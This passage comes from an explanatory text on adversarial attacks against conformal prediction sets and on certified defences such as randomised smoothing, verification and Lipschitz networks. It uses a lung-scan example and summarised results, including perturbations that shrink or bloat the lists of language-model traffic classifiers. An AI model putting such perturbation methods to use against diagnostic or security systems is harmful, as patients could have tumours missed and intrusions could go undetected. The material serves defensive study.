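Conformal prediction builds its lists of possible answers from the model's probabilities. An attacker who can shift those probabilities can remove the true answer from a list, or add so many wrong answers that the list is useless.

In the earlier lung-scan example, the hospital lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. Suppose an attacker perturbs one patient's scan.

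| | Benign | Tumour | Infection | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 | benign, tumour |
| Attack that removes an answer | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.14 | benign |
| Attack that adds an answer | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 | all three |

"Benign" is the most probable diagnosis in every row. If the patient has a tumour, the first attack removes it from the list, and the physician sees only "benign". A list with a single diagnosis indicates the most certainty a prediction set can express. The attacker only has to lower the tumour's probability by just over five points. Someone who wants tumours missed can lower that probability on every scan without knowing any diagnoses, because for patients without a tumour the lists just get shorter.

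### Which step of the proof fails

In the proof for 19 calibration scans, the list contains the new patient's true diagnosis exactly when the score for that diagnosis is among the 18 smallest of all 20 scores. This still holds under attack because it depends only on how the scores are sorted. But the proof also requires the new score to be equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, which fails because the attacker has changed that score and left the other 19 alone.

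In the example, the tumour's score rises from 0.75 to 0.84, just above the threshold of 0.80, and its rank moves from 18th to 19th.

Coverage under attack is then simply the share of attacked scores that are still at or below the threshold q:

P(Y ∈ C(x′)) = P(s(x′, Y) ≤ q) = F_adv(q).

Here x′ is the perturbed scan, Y the true diagnosis and s the nonconformity score. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) gives the formula in this form and points out that its value can fall towards zero. The hospital chose q so that about 90% of clean scores would be below it, but this does not limit the scores of attacked scans.

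Suppose that 90% of patients have a true score of at most 0.80, 75% of at most 0.50, and 50% of at most 0.25. An attacker who can raise every true score by 0.30 reduces coverage to 75%, and one who can raise it by 0.55 reduces coverage to 50%. Li also derives which cases lose coverage. If S is the clean score and G the most by which the attacker can raise it, the lost coverage is P(q − G < S ≤ q). With q = 0.80 and G = 0.30, the attack removes the true diagnosis from the list for the 15% of patients whose clean scores are between 0.50 and 0.80, where it was only narrowly included.

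An attacker who must keep the top answer unchanged can reduce coverage only by a limited amount. The most probable of three diagnoses always has a probability of at least one third, so it passes the 0.20 cut-off. The list therefore still includes the true diagnosis for every patient the model diagnoses correctly. If the model is right for 75% of patients, this attacker can reduce coverage from 90% to no lower than 75%. That is still serious, because the 15% affected are the patients whose list had included the true diagnosis when the top answer was wrong.

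### How far coverage falls

In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) calibrated prediction sets on ordinary images with a coverage target of 90%, then perturbed the test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack that changes pixel values in many small steps. With the score 1 − p, coverage fell to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet.

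The perturbations were tiny. On the CIFAR images, their combined size was at most 0.125, or about half a brightness level out of 255 if spread evenly over the image. On ImageNet, the limit was 0.25, or less than a fifth of a level. But PGD alters the image to make the top answer wrong, so these figures do not show what an attacker could do without changing that answer.

Li studied language models that sort records of network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic and types of attack. The target was 95% coverage. Random changes to the features that an intruder controls, such as packet counts and durations, reduced coverage to 85%, 39% and 9% on three collections of traffic. Li then simulated an intruder who tries 20 random changes to each record and keeps the one that most lowers the model's probability for the true category. On the collection where coverage had been 9%, it fell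 to between 0% and 0.6% for all three models. Li made these changes in a table of features, and some may be impossible to produce with real traffic.

### Good coverage, useless lists

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, found instead that coverage stayed good when they attacked ordinary image classifiers with PGD, changing each pixel by up to 8/255. But the lists grew to include nearly all 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and nearly all 100 of CIFAR-100. On unperturbed images, the lists averaged 1.03 classes for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100.

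The difference is that Liu and colleagues perturbed the calibration images as well as the test images. (They attribute this set-up to Gendler and colleagues, but that paper describes clean calibration images.) With both sets perturbed in the same way, the scores are exchangeable again and the guarantee holds. But the model now gives the true class such a low probability on many calibration images that the threshold rises until the prediction sets include almost every class. So the same kind of attack can cause missing answers or oversized sets, depending on how the defender set the threshold.

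An attack can succeed even if coverage stays at 90%, because a prediction set that includes nearly every class provides almost no information. If a hospital defers every patient whose set contains more than one diagnosis to its physicians, they will have to read nearly all the scans.

### An attack designed to lengthen lists

PGD lengthens lists only as a side effect. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack for this purpose, called OPSA (optimal size attack). The attacker needs full access to the model and the true answer y for each image, but doesn't need to know the error rate α or the threshold. The attack looks for the perturbation, within the size limit, that maximises

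M = Σ σ((f_k − f_y)/T), summed over all answers k.

Here f_k is the model's raw score for answer k, before it becomes a probability, and T is a constant. The function σ is close to 1 if answer k scores far above the true answer and close to 0 if it scores far below. M is roughly the number of answers that rank above the true one. Any list that includes the true answer must also include all of those, whatever the threshold.

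With T = 1, the value used in the experiments, each term equals p_k/(p_k + p_y), where p is the probability. For the patient with a tumour, M is 1.55 without an attack, 1.64 with the perturbation that puts all three diagnoses on the list, and 1.78 with the one that removes the tumour from it. OPSA would therefore choose the second perturbation, which shortens this patient's list. OPSA lengthens lists only if the defender's threshold has risen to keep the true answers on them.

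That was the case in the experiments, because Bao and colleagues also attacked the calibration images. The table shows the average number of classes per list on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255, and coverage was between 88% and 91%. All the models had some form of adversarial training.

| Type of adversarial training | No attack | PGD, 40 steps | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
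| One-step attack (FGSM) | 2.00 | 7.07 | 7.29 |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| OPSA | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 |

OPSA produced the longest lists in every row but the last, but they were at most 0.22 classes longer than PGD's. Ordinary attacks such as PGD are probably a bigger concern for defenders than specialised attacks on list length, because they do nearly as much damage and are already in standard software.

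### Adversarial training and list length

On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the average prediction set under PGD attack from nearly 100 classes to about 24. That is still ten times the size of an ordinary model's sets on clean images. The adversarially trained model was right on 69% of clean images.

Training that makes the top answer more robust doesn't necessarily shorten the lists. TRADES and MART, two refinements of adversarial training, usually increase accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, MART increased accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, from 25% to 27%, but the average list grew from 14.3 classes to 15.3. Liu and colleagues attribute the longer lists to models spreading their probability over more answers. List length depends on how far down the ranking the true answer falls when the model is wrong, which accuracy doesn't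 measure.

The attack that lowers accuracy the most does not always lengthen lists the most. AutoAttack produced lists averaging 14 classes, compared with 24 for PGD, probably because AutoAttack stops changing an image once the top answer is wrong.

Liu and colleagues therefore changed the training. One version gives more weight to images whose true class ranks near the top but not first, since the model can still learn to rank those higher. Another penalises the model for spreading its probability over many classes. Under AutoAttack, the first version cut the average CIFAR-100 prediction set from 14.3 classes to 11.6, but it also reduced accuracy. Both versions still shrank the sets when the attacker tried to maximise the model's uncertainty instead of its errors, but by less, from 23.8 classes to 22.9 and 21.8.

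Adversarial training can lengthen lists even when nobody attacks. In the table above, the model trained on PGD lists more than four of the ten classes for clean images. The method also assumes that real attacks resemble those used in training. The model trained only on one-step attacks produced lists of 2.0 classes on clean images and 7.1 under PGD with the same per-pixel limit.

### Calibrating on attacked examples

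A hospital can also raise the threshold without changing the model. It perturbs its calibration scans the way it expects an attacker to perturb new ones, then calibrates on the perturbed scans. Suppose this raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, so the hospital lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.10. The attacked scan with probabilities of 0.70, 0.16 and 0.14 now gets all three diagnoses, including the tumour. But this patient's scan would get all three even without an attack, and other patients' sets can grow too.

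The guarantee is exact only if the attacker uses the same method at the same strength. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, ask what happens when the strengths differ. They show that for a given attack, coverage rises with the strength used in calibration. Then they work out which attack strengths keep coverage within a tolerance β of the target, for example between 88% and 92%. For small perturbations, the length of this range is approximately

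β/(G × g),

where G is how quickly a perturbation changes the probability of the true answer, and g is how densely the cases are packed around the threshold. Suppose each extra brightness level changes the true diagnosis's probability by 0.01, and 5% of patients have true scores in a band 0.10 wide around the threshold, so g = 0.5. With β = 0.02, the range is 0.02/(0.01 × 0.5) = 4 brightness levels long. If calibrating at 8/255 protected against attacks between 6/255 and 10/255, calibrating at a higher strength would move the range upwards without making it longer. A hospital that prepared for strong attacks would then have coverage above the band, and longer lists than it needed, against weak ones.

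Qian and Xing found that the range of tolerated attack strengths was longer when they calibrated at 16/255 than at 8/255. This doesn't contradict their theory, which is an approximation for small perturbations, but it makes the formula a poor guide to how much protection a hospital would get. They also used the one-step attack for both calibration and testing. Bao and colleagues found that PGD produced longer lists than the one-step attack at the same 8/255 on most models, so a range of tolerated strengths for one attack doesn't carry over to another.

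Li tested this defence against an attacker who adapts. Calibrating on randomly perturbed traffic restored coverage to about 95%. The lists stayed short on one of the three collections, but on another they averaged 4.2 of the 5 categories. The intruder who tries 20 changes and keeps the worst reduced coverage on that second collection to about 87% for one model and 76% to 79% for another.

Li proves that coverage is at least 1 − α − δ, where δ is the total variation distance between the calibration scores and the attacked scores, or the largest difference between the probabilities their distributions give to any event. The defender can't compute δ in advance because it depends on what the attacker does. After an attack, a fall in coverage from 95% to 76% shows only that δ was at least 0.19. As an alternative, Li hides from the model every feature that the intruder can influence, directly or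 indirectly. The 20-try attack then had no effect, but the models lost 7 to 14 points of accuracy. Hiding features doesn't help with a perturbed scan, because the attacker can change any pixel.

A hospital also has to decide how many calibration scans to perturb. If it expects attacks on 5% of patients and perturbs 5% of its calibration scans, the 90% coverage guarantee holds, but only on average across all patients. Every attacked patient's list could omit the true diagnosis if the other patients' lists included it 94.7% of the time, since 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90. To protect the attacked patients, the hospital has to calibrate on attacked scans alone and accept longer lists for everyone else.

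### A game against a list of attacks

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can prepare for several. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) computes a separate threshold for each attack on a list and uses the highest. This threshold is at least as high as the one calibrated for each listed attack, so coverage is at least 90% whichever of them occurs.

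They then choose the model by treating the problem as a zero-sum game. The attacker picks an attack to make the average list as long as possible, and the defender picks a model, or a random mixture of models, to make it as short as possible. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

In one test, the model had to identify 11 abdominal organs in small CT images. The table shows the average number of organs listed with the highest threshold. The SPSA attack only queries the model, and CW looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

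| Model | No attack | One-step | PGD | SPSA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.01 | 9.58 | 8.93 | 9.46 | 9.34 |
| Trained on one-step attack | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Trained on PGD | 1.24 | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| Trained on SPSA | 1.34 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.47 |

At equilibrium, the attacker uses PGD and the defender uses the model trained on the one-step attack, which gives 1.47, and neither side can do better by switching alone. Luo and colleagues likewise report that the best strategy is often a single robust model rather than a mixture. The choice among the three trained models hardly matters here, because their results differ by about 0.1 organs.

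Adversarial training matters far more than the game. With an ordinary threshold, the ordinary model listed an average of 1.27 organs per clean image, and the cautious threshold increased this to 5.01. The cautious threshold added almost nothing to the adversarially trained models' lists, because the attacks barely moved their scores. However, these models may be less robust than they look, because the procedure for solving the game computes every perturbation on the ordinary model, whereas a capable attacker would target the model in use.

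The game also assumes that the attacker wants long lists. An attacker who wants tumours missed could instead concentrate on the 10% of patients whose lists may omit the true diagnosis. A later version, *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2026), was tested on everyday photographs and likewise limits its guarantee to a known set of attacks.

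Even within that set, the proof in the 2024 paper covers only an attacker who uses the same attack on everyone. Suppose each of four attacks removes the true diagnosis for a different 10% of patients. An attacker who picks the most harmful attack for each patient could then remove it for 40%. The defender can prepare for this by calibrating on each scan's worst score over all the attacks, but an attack that isn't on the list can still succeed. To rule that out, the defender needs a proven limit on how far any perturbation of a given size can raise a score. Gendler and colleagues base their proposed remedy on such a limit.

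## Prediction sets with guarantees against bounded input changes

A hospital that calibrates on attacked scans has a guarantee only for the attacks it tried. Robust conformal prediction aims for a guarantee against every change up to a stated size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet:

P(Y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − X‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

X is the patient's clean scan, Y is the true diagnosis, x̃ is the scan that reaches the model, and C(x̃) is the list of diagnoses. With α = 0.1, for at least 90% of patients, no change of size ε or less can take the true diagnosis off the list. This guarantee holds even if an attacker picks the most harmful such change for each patient.

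Most of the methods below measure the total change to an image by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

### Widening the list by a fixed amount

Suppose someone can prove that no allowed change moves any nonconformity score by more than M. The hospital calibrates on clean scans to get a threshold q, then lists every diagnosis with a score of at most q + M. Gendler and colleagues introduced this rule. It works because, for at least 90% of patients, the true diagnosis has a score of at most q on the clean scan. An attack adds at most M, so the score on the attacked scan is at most q + M, and the true diagnosis stays on the list.

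In the lung-scan example, the threshold is 0.80, so the ordinary list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. If no allowed change can move a probability by more than 0.10, the cut-off drops to 0.10.

| | Benign | Tumour | Infection | Ordinary list | Widened list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 | benign, tumour | all three |
| Attacked scan | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.14 | benign | all three |

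The hospital can't tell which scans an attacker has changed, so it has to widen every patient's list. This puts the tumour back on the attacked patient's list, but the clean scan's list now also includes all three diagnoses and no longer rules any out.

The guarantee also does not stop an attacker from lengthening lists. Suppose a clean scan has probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so even the widened list contains only "benign". An attacker who changes them to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 stays within the limit of 0.10, but the physician now sees all three diagnoses.

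The limit M need not be the same for every scan. Jeary and colleagues describe two ways to use limits that vary.

- At test time, the hospital computes the lowest score that each diagnosis could have on any scan within ε of the one it received. It lists the diagnosis if that score is at or below the ordinary threshold. The clean scan is somewhere within ε of the received one, so its score can't be lower than this.
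- At calibration time, the hospital computes the highest score that an attack could give the true diagnosis on each calibration scan, and takes the threshold from those scores. New scans then need no extra work.

The second version can change which calibration scan sets the threshold. Suppose the four highest of the 19 calibration scores are 0.60, 0.69, 0.80 and 0.91, and an attack could raise them to at most 0.66, 0.86, 0.83 and 0.93. The threshold, which is the 18th smallest score, rises from 0.80 to 0.86 and now comes from the scan that used to rank 17th. The guarantee holds because the new patient's worst possible score is exchangeable with those of the calibration scans, and the actual attack can't raise the patient's score above that value.

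### Bounding the score with random noise

For an ordinary neural network, M is usually too large to be useful, because a tiny change to the scan can move a predicted probability from near 0 to near 1. Gendler and colleagues therefore use randomised smoothing, as in the calibration certificates described earlier. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the scan, then average the copies' scores. A small shift in the scan barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the average score much, for any network.

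To find the exact limit, imagine the network that would help the attacker most. Its score is 1 for every image on one side of a flat boundary and 0 for every image on the other, and the attack moves the scan straight towards the side with score 1. Only the noise in that direction matters. If the clean scan lies a distance a inside that side, the average score is

p = Φ(a/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. (If the scan starts on the other side, a is negative.) Moving the scan by ε raises the average to Φ((a + ε)/σ). No other network with the same starting average can do worse, so in general

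Φ⁻¹(average after attack) ≤ Φ⁻¹(average before attack) + ε/σ.

If the hospital uses Φ⁻¹ of the average as its score, M is therefore ε/σ for any model. With a threshold of 0.80 for the average score, the correction is as follows.

| Noise σ | ε/σ | Corrected threshold | Lowest average probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0.967 | 0.03 |
| 2ε | 0.5 | 0.910 | 0.09 |
| 4ε | 0.25 | 0.862 | 0.14 |

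The table assumes that noise doesn't change the model's probabilities, so more noise appears to be better, and in the last row the infection, at 0.13, would stay off the list. In practice, noise makes scans harder to read, which raises the threshold before any correction. Gendler and colleagues got the shortest lists on CIFAR-100 with σ at about 2ε.

The noise is large: for the limit of 0.125 used on CIFAR images, or about half a brightness level per pixel value, the matching σ of 0.25 is about 64 levels. The model therefore had to be trained on noisy images, which lowered its accuracy on clean ones.

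On CIFAR-10, smoothing the score without widening the list raised coverage under attack from 27% to 87%, and widening took it slightly above 90%. Most of the gain therefore came before the widening that the proof requires. Some of it probably came from training on noisy images, since the ordinary lists used a model trained on clean ones.

### A gap in the proof and its repair

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image and 64 of each ImageNet photograph. Their limit of ε/σ applies to the exact average, but their method compares these estimates, and they left a bound on the estimation error to future work. The guarantee therefore holds only as the number of copies approaches infinity.

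*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) closes the gap with a method called RSCP+. It allows for error in two estimates, the one for the attacked scan and the one the clean scan would have received, since each may differ from its exact average. Each error may exceed its allowance with a small probability β. To compensate, the hospital calibrates for coverage of 1 − α + 2β, which is 90.2% if α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

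The second allowance raises the threshold for the average score by

√(ln(1/β)/(2n)),

where n is the number of noisy copies. With 256 copies this is 0.116, and with 1,024 it is 0.058. In the lung-scan example, 1,024 copies raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.858, and the correction for the attack then raises it to 0.942. The hospital has to list every diagnosis with an average probability of at least 0.06, even before allowing for the error in the attacked scan's own estimate.

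If the threshold is already 0.95, as it can easily be with 100 possible answers, adding 0.058 takes it past 1, so every answer goes on the list. Yan and colleagues found that this often happened. They proposed a training method that makes the model's scores better suited to the procedure. They also proposed transforming the scores after training, using a further set of labelled cases, so that raising the threshold adds fewer answers.

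### Verifying the network

Jeary and colleagues' method, VRCP, replaces noise with software that works out what a network could output for any input within ε of the original. The simplest such software passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. The software then passes that range to the next layer.

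The resulting range is always valid but can be much too wide, because the calculation ignores links between values. If a and b depend on the same pixel and always rise together, the true value of 2a − b might stay at 0.7. The excess width accumulates over many layers. The verifiers that Jeary and colleagues used track some of these links. Other verifiers compute exact ranges but take far too long on large networks.

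They compared VRCP with ordinary lists and with the repaired smoothing method, with a 90% coverage target and 1,024 noisy copies. The attacks had a total size of at most 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other two datasets. Each cell shows coverage under attack and the average number of classes listed.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
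| Ordinary lists | 87.8%, 1.7 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| RSCP+ | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| RSCP+ with transformed scores | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| VRCP at test time | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
| VRCP at calibration time | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

RSCP+ always included every class in its prediction sets. Transforming the scores helped, but the results depended heavily on which cases the researchers used to fit the transformation. VRCP produced the smallest sets with a guarantee, and its results varied little.

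These results are less impressive given how weak the attacks were. In the first row, ordinary lists lost only one or two points of coverage, and VRCP made the lists about two to three and a half times as long to recover those points. A hospital that only wanted to withstand this particular attack could probably calibrate for 93% coverage instead. The longer lists do come with a proof that no other attack of the same size can push coverage below the target. But coverage of 96% to 99% when the target was 90% suggests that much of the extra length comes from the verifier's ranges being wider than necessary.

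VRCP can also handle a limit on the change to each pixel instead of the total change. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of a quarter of a brightness level per color value, it raised coverage under attack from 87% to 95% at test time, while the average prediction set grew from 1.7 classes to 2.3. VRCP also works for numerical predictions. In one simulated game, where the model predicted total reward, the strongest attack reduced the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals to 75%. VRCP raised coverage to 98.5%, with intervals about 75% longer.

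Verification time depends on the network. It was about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 model and 7.2 seconds for a larger CIFAR-100 model, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing. For the TinyImageNet model, Jeary and colleagues switched to a faster, looser verifier that took 0.2 seconds. They expect the method to fail on large networks because exact verifiers are too slow and the bounds from fast verifiers are too loose.

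### Networks that can't change quickly

Another option is to build a network whose outputs can't change much when its input changes slightly. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid bound for the whole network, but for an ordinary network this bound is usually too large to be useful. For example, ten layers that each have a constant of 3 give a bound of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If every layer has a constant of 1, the bound for the whole network is also 1.

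Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, train networks of this kind. They turn the raw output f for each answer into a score,

s = 1 − sigmoid((f − b)/T),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and b and T are constants. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so a total change of ε moves the score by at most

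M = ε/(4T).

With ε = 0.02 and T = 0.05, M is 0.02/0.20 = 0.10, the figure used in the lung-scan example. A larger T would make M smaller, but it would also move the scores closer together, so it wouldn't necessarily shorten the lists.

The hospital computes M once and adds it to the threshold. Each new scan then needs only one ordinary pass through the network, which makes the method feasible for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With ε = 0.02 and a 90% target, Massena and colleagues got lists averaging 111 classes, with 97.4% coverage, in 0.012 seconds per image. A smoothing method called CAS listed all 1,000 classes and took 7.9 seconds.

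A list of 111 classes is hardly usable, though, and it guards against only a tiny attack. A total change of 0.02, spread evenly over the image, alters each number in it by about a hundredth of a brightness level. The comparison also put CAS at a disadvantage by using only 1,024 noisy copies per image, about a tenth of what its developers used.

The hospital must also use a network built in this way and can't add the guarantee to a model it has already bought. Networks based on attention, the mechanism behind most language models and many recent image models, generally have no finite Lipschitz constant. The guarantee also applies only to a limit on the total change to the image, not to a limit on the change to each pixel.

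### Getting more from noisy copies

The ε/σ correction assumes the worst network that could have the same average score. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, which introduced CAS, rules out some of these bad networks by using the whole distribution of the noisy copies' scores.

Suppose the average score of a diagnosis is 0.50 and ε/σ is 0.5. If nothing else is known, the attack could raise the average to Φ(0.5) = 0.69, because half the copies might score 0 and half 1. If half the copies are known to score 0.4 and half 0.6, the attack can still raise the share scoring 0.6 from 50% to 69%, but the average rises only to 0.31 × 0.4 + 0.69 × 0.6 = 0.54. Because the possible rise is smaller, the threshold is lower and the list is shorter.

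In the paper's experiments, CAS produced shorter lists than the method of Gendler and colleagues at every attack size. The difference was largest when both methods allowed for estimation error. The older method then listed nearly all ten CIFAR-10 classes at the larger attack sizes, while CAS's lists stayed short. However, CAS has to estimate a whole distribution for each image, which it did using 10,000 noisy copies.

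In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) reduced the required number of noisy copies to about 150 on CIFAR-10. Their method, BinCP, replaces the average with a count of how many copies pass a test.

1. Choose a pass rate, such as 60%.
2. For each calibration scan, make noisy copies and find the highest probability that at least 60% of them give to the true diagnosis.
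3. Calibrate as usual on these probabilities to get a cut-off τ.
4. For a new scan, list a diagnosis if at least 60% of the noisy copies give it a probability of at least τ.

This gives an ordinary 90% guarantee on clean scans. To make it robust, the hospital only has to lower the pass rate in step 4. An attack of size ε can reduce a pass rate of 60% to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) − ε/σ),

which is 40% if ε/σ = 0.5. Any diagnosis that passes on the clean scan must therefore pass on at least 40% of the attacked scan's copies. Suppose 66% of a clean scan's copies pass for "tumour". An attacker can reduce this to 46% at worst, so the tumour stays on the list.

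The limit depends only on the 60% and on ε/σ, so the hospital computes it once, whereas CAS computes a separate limit for every calibration case. Counting passes also needs fewer copies, because the number of passes follows a binomial distribution, which has tight confidence limits. With 2,000 copies per image and a 90% target on ImageNet, CAS listed every class, while BinCP listed far fewer.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also report lists half as long as VRCP's for a total change of 0.02. But the two methods used different networks, so the difference may not come from the method alone. Neither Zargarbashi and Bojchevski nor Massena and colleagues tested BinCP against the Lipschitz method, so it is unclear which of the two a hospital should prefer if it can choose its network freely.

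The methods place very different demands on whoever runs them.

| Method | Work for each new scan | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ | 1,024 noisy copies in the comparison above | outputs only |
| CAS | about 10,000 noisy copies | outputs only |
| BinCP | about 150 noisy copies | outputs only |
| VRCP at test time | one verification, 0.2 to 7 seconds | full access, modest size |
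| VRCP at calibration time | one ordinary pass | full access, modest size |
| Lipschitz method | one ordinary pass | a specially built network |

The smoothing methods work with any model and use only its outputs, but they give short lists only if the model is accurate on very noisy scans, which usually requires training it for that.

### Keeping the short list and measuring the risk

If a hospital decides that protection against attacks doesn't justify longer lists for everyone, it can keep its ordinary lists and find out how far an attack could reduce their coverage.

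Gendler and colleagues proposed a formula that computes the minimum coverage from the calibration data. Massena and colleagues found an error in its proof, which treats that minimum as a number fixed in advance. The CAS paper repeated the error. The error doesn't affect the guarantee for widened lists.

Massena and colleagues avoid the problem by using a second set of labelled cases. They compute the highest score that an attack could give the true answer in each case, then take the fraction of these scores at or below the ordinary threshold and subtract a margin for chance. Suppose that, for 800 of 1,000 extra scans, the true diagnosis would stay in the prediction set under any attack of size ε. The hospital could then say with 95% confidence that coverage under attack is at least about 74%. The margin is this wide because the statement holds for all attack sizes at once, so the hospital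 can find the minimum coverage for several values of ε without choosing one beforehand.

This seems a sensible first step for most hospitals. If the minimum is 88%, widening the lists is probably not worthwhile.

### Settling for less than the worst case

Other methods produce shorter lists by weakening the guarantee. In *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (2023), Ghosh and colleagues guarantee coverage for most random perturbations instead of all possible ones. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski describe the method as taking two quantiles, the first over the scores that random changes give to a single case and the second over the calibration cases. The lists are shorter because the threshold doesn't account for the rare changes that do the most damage.

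An attacker looks for those rare changes. In the earlier model that adds up 10,000 pixel values, moving every pixel by 6/255 in the worst direction changed the log-odds by 2.35. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 6/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the log-odds typically move by about 0.024. A guarantee for random changes is useful against a noisy scanner but protects little against someone who computes the worst direction.

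Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, relaxed the guarantee differently, allowing a small share of inputs to fail while still considering the worst change to each input. Their method, ProxC, applies to a model's single predicted answer rather than a prediction set. With randomised smoothing, certifying that no change up to a given size can alter this answer takes about 2,000 passes through the model per image.

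ProxC replaces the certificate with a rule that takes little compute. The rule approves an answer if the model is confident enough on one noisy copy of the image. To set the confidence cut-off, the developer runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. The rule can approve an answer that an attack has changed only on images that fail the full certificate, so the developer picks the lowest cut-off at which the rule rarely approves images that fail.

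To stay below 5% under attack, false approvals must be rarer than that on the clean calibration images. The required rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − ε/σ). The table shows this rate for σ = 0.5, along with results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Total change | Required rate in calibration | Certified by smoothing | Approved by ProxC | False approvals measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
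| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.5% | none | |

The last row has no result for ProxC because the calibration set was too small. With at most 500 images, the method can't establish a rate below about 0.2%, and establishing 0.08% would require about 1,200 images. A version that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image reaches 0.75 with another model and approves 39% of images at that value.

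At the smallest attack size, ProxC needs 50 passes to produce an answer and one to approve it, instead of a total of 2,000. If the developer runs the full certificate whenever ProxC rejects an image, the combined system approves 72% of images and uses an average of 829 passes per image.

The 5% limit is a share of all images, including those ProxC rejects. If ProxC approves 56% of images, up to 5/56, or about 9%, of the approved answers could be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as checking large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. A hospital could use it for the second task, but ProxC's approval would be a poor reason to skip a physician's review.

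### Attacks outside the guarantee

All these guarantees require the hospital to choose ε in advance. If no change of the assumed size can move a probability by more than 0.10, the widened list in the lung-scan example has a cut-off of 0.10. A slightly larger attack might lower the tumour's probability by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09, and the list would again omit the tumour. Choosing a large ε to be safe makes every list longer, even when nobody attacks.

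These methods protect against changes far smaller than those in the attack experiments. Changing every number in a CIFAR image by 8/255, a common limit in those experiments, produces a total change of 1.74. That is 14 times the limit Gendler and colleagues used and 58 times the largest total change in the comparison by Jeary and colleagues. Protecting against it with the usual σ = 2ε would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and no model could classify an image that noisy.

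The way a method measures change matters as much as the limit. Suppose a small black sticker on a white part of a road sign covers 5 × 5 pixels of a 32 × 32 colour image. It changes 75 numbers by 1 each, for a total change of √75, or about 8.7. A driver would hardly notice the sticker, but the change is about 290 times the limit of 0.03. Cropping an image or moving it sideways by a few pixels can also produce a large total change. None of the guarantees above is useful against an object that someone places in the scene.

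For some data, the natural limit on an attacker's changes differs between additions and deletions. If an attacker can delete up to three entries from a patient's record but add only one, the hospital has to consider up to three additions and one deletion when it works backwards from the copy it received to the clean record. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski build this reversal into their method.

Robust coverage is still marginal. If it is exactly 90% for 1,000 patients, an attacker can make the lists of about 100 of them wrong. An attacker who can alter only 50 scans, but who knows the model and the true diagnoses, will choose all 50 from those 100 patients. Every attacked patient then gets a list without their true diagnosis, and the guarantee still holds. As with ordinary coverage, those 100 patients could all come from one group.

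Finally, the clean scans must be exchangeable with the calibration scans, so a change in the hospital's patients can break a robust guarantee just as it can break an ordinary one. Most of these methods also require calibration scans that no one has tampered with. An attacker who can lower the calibration scores lowers the threshold for every patient, and adding M may not raise it enough.

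## Corrupted training and calibration data

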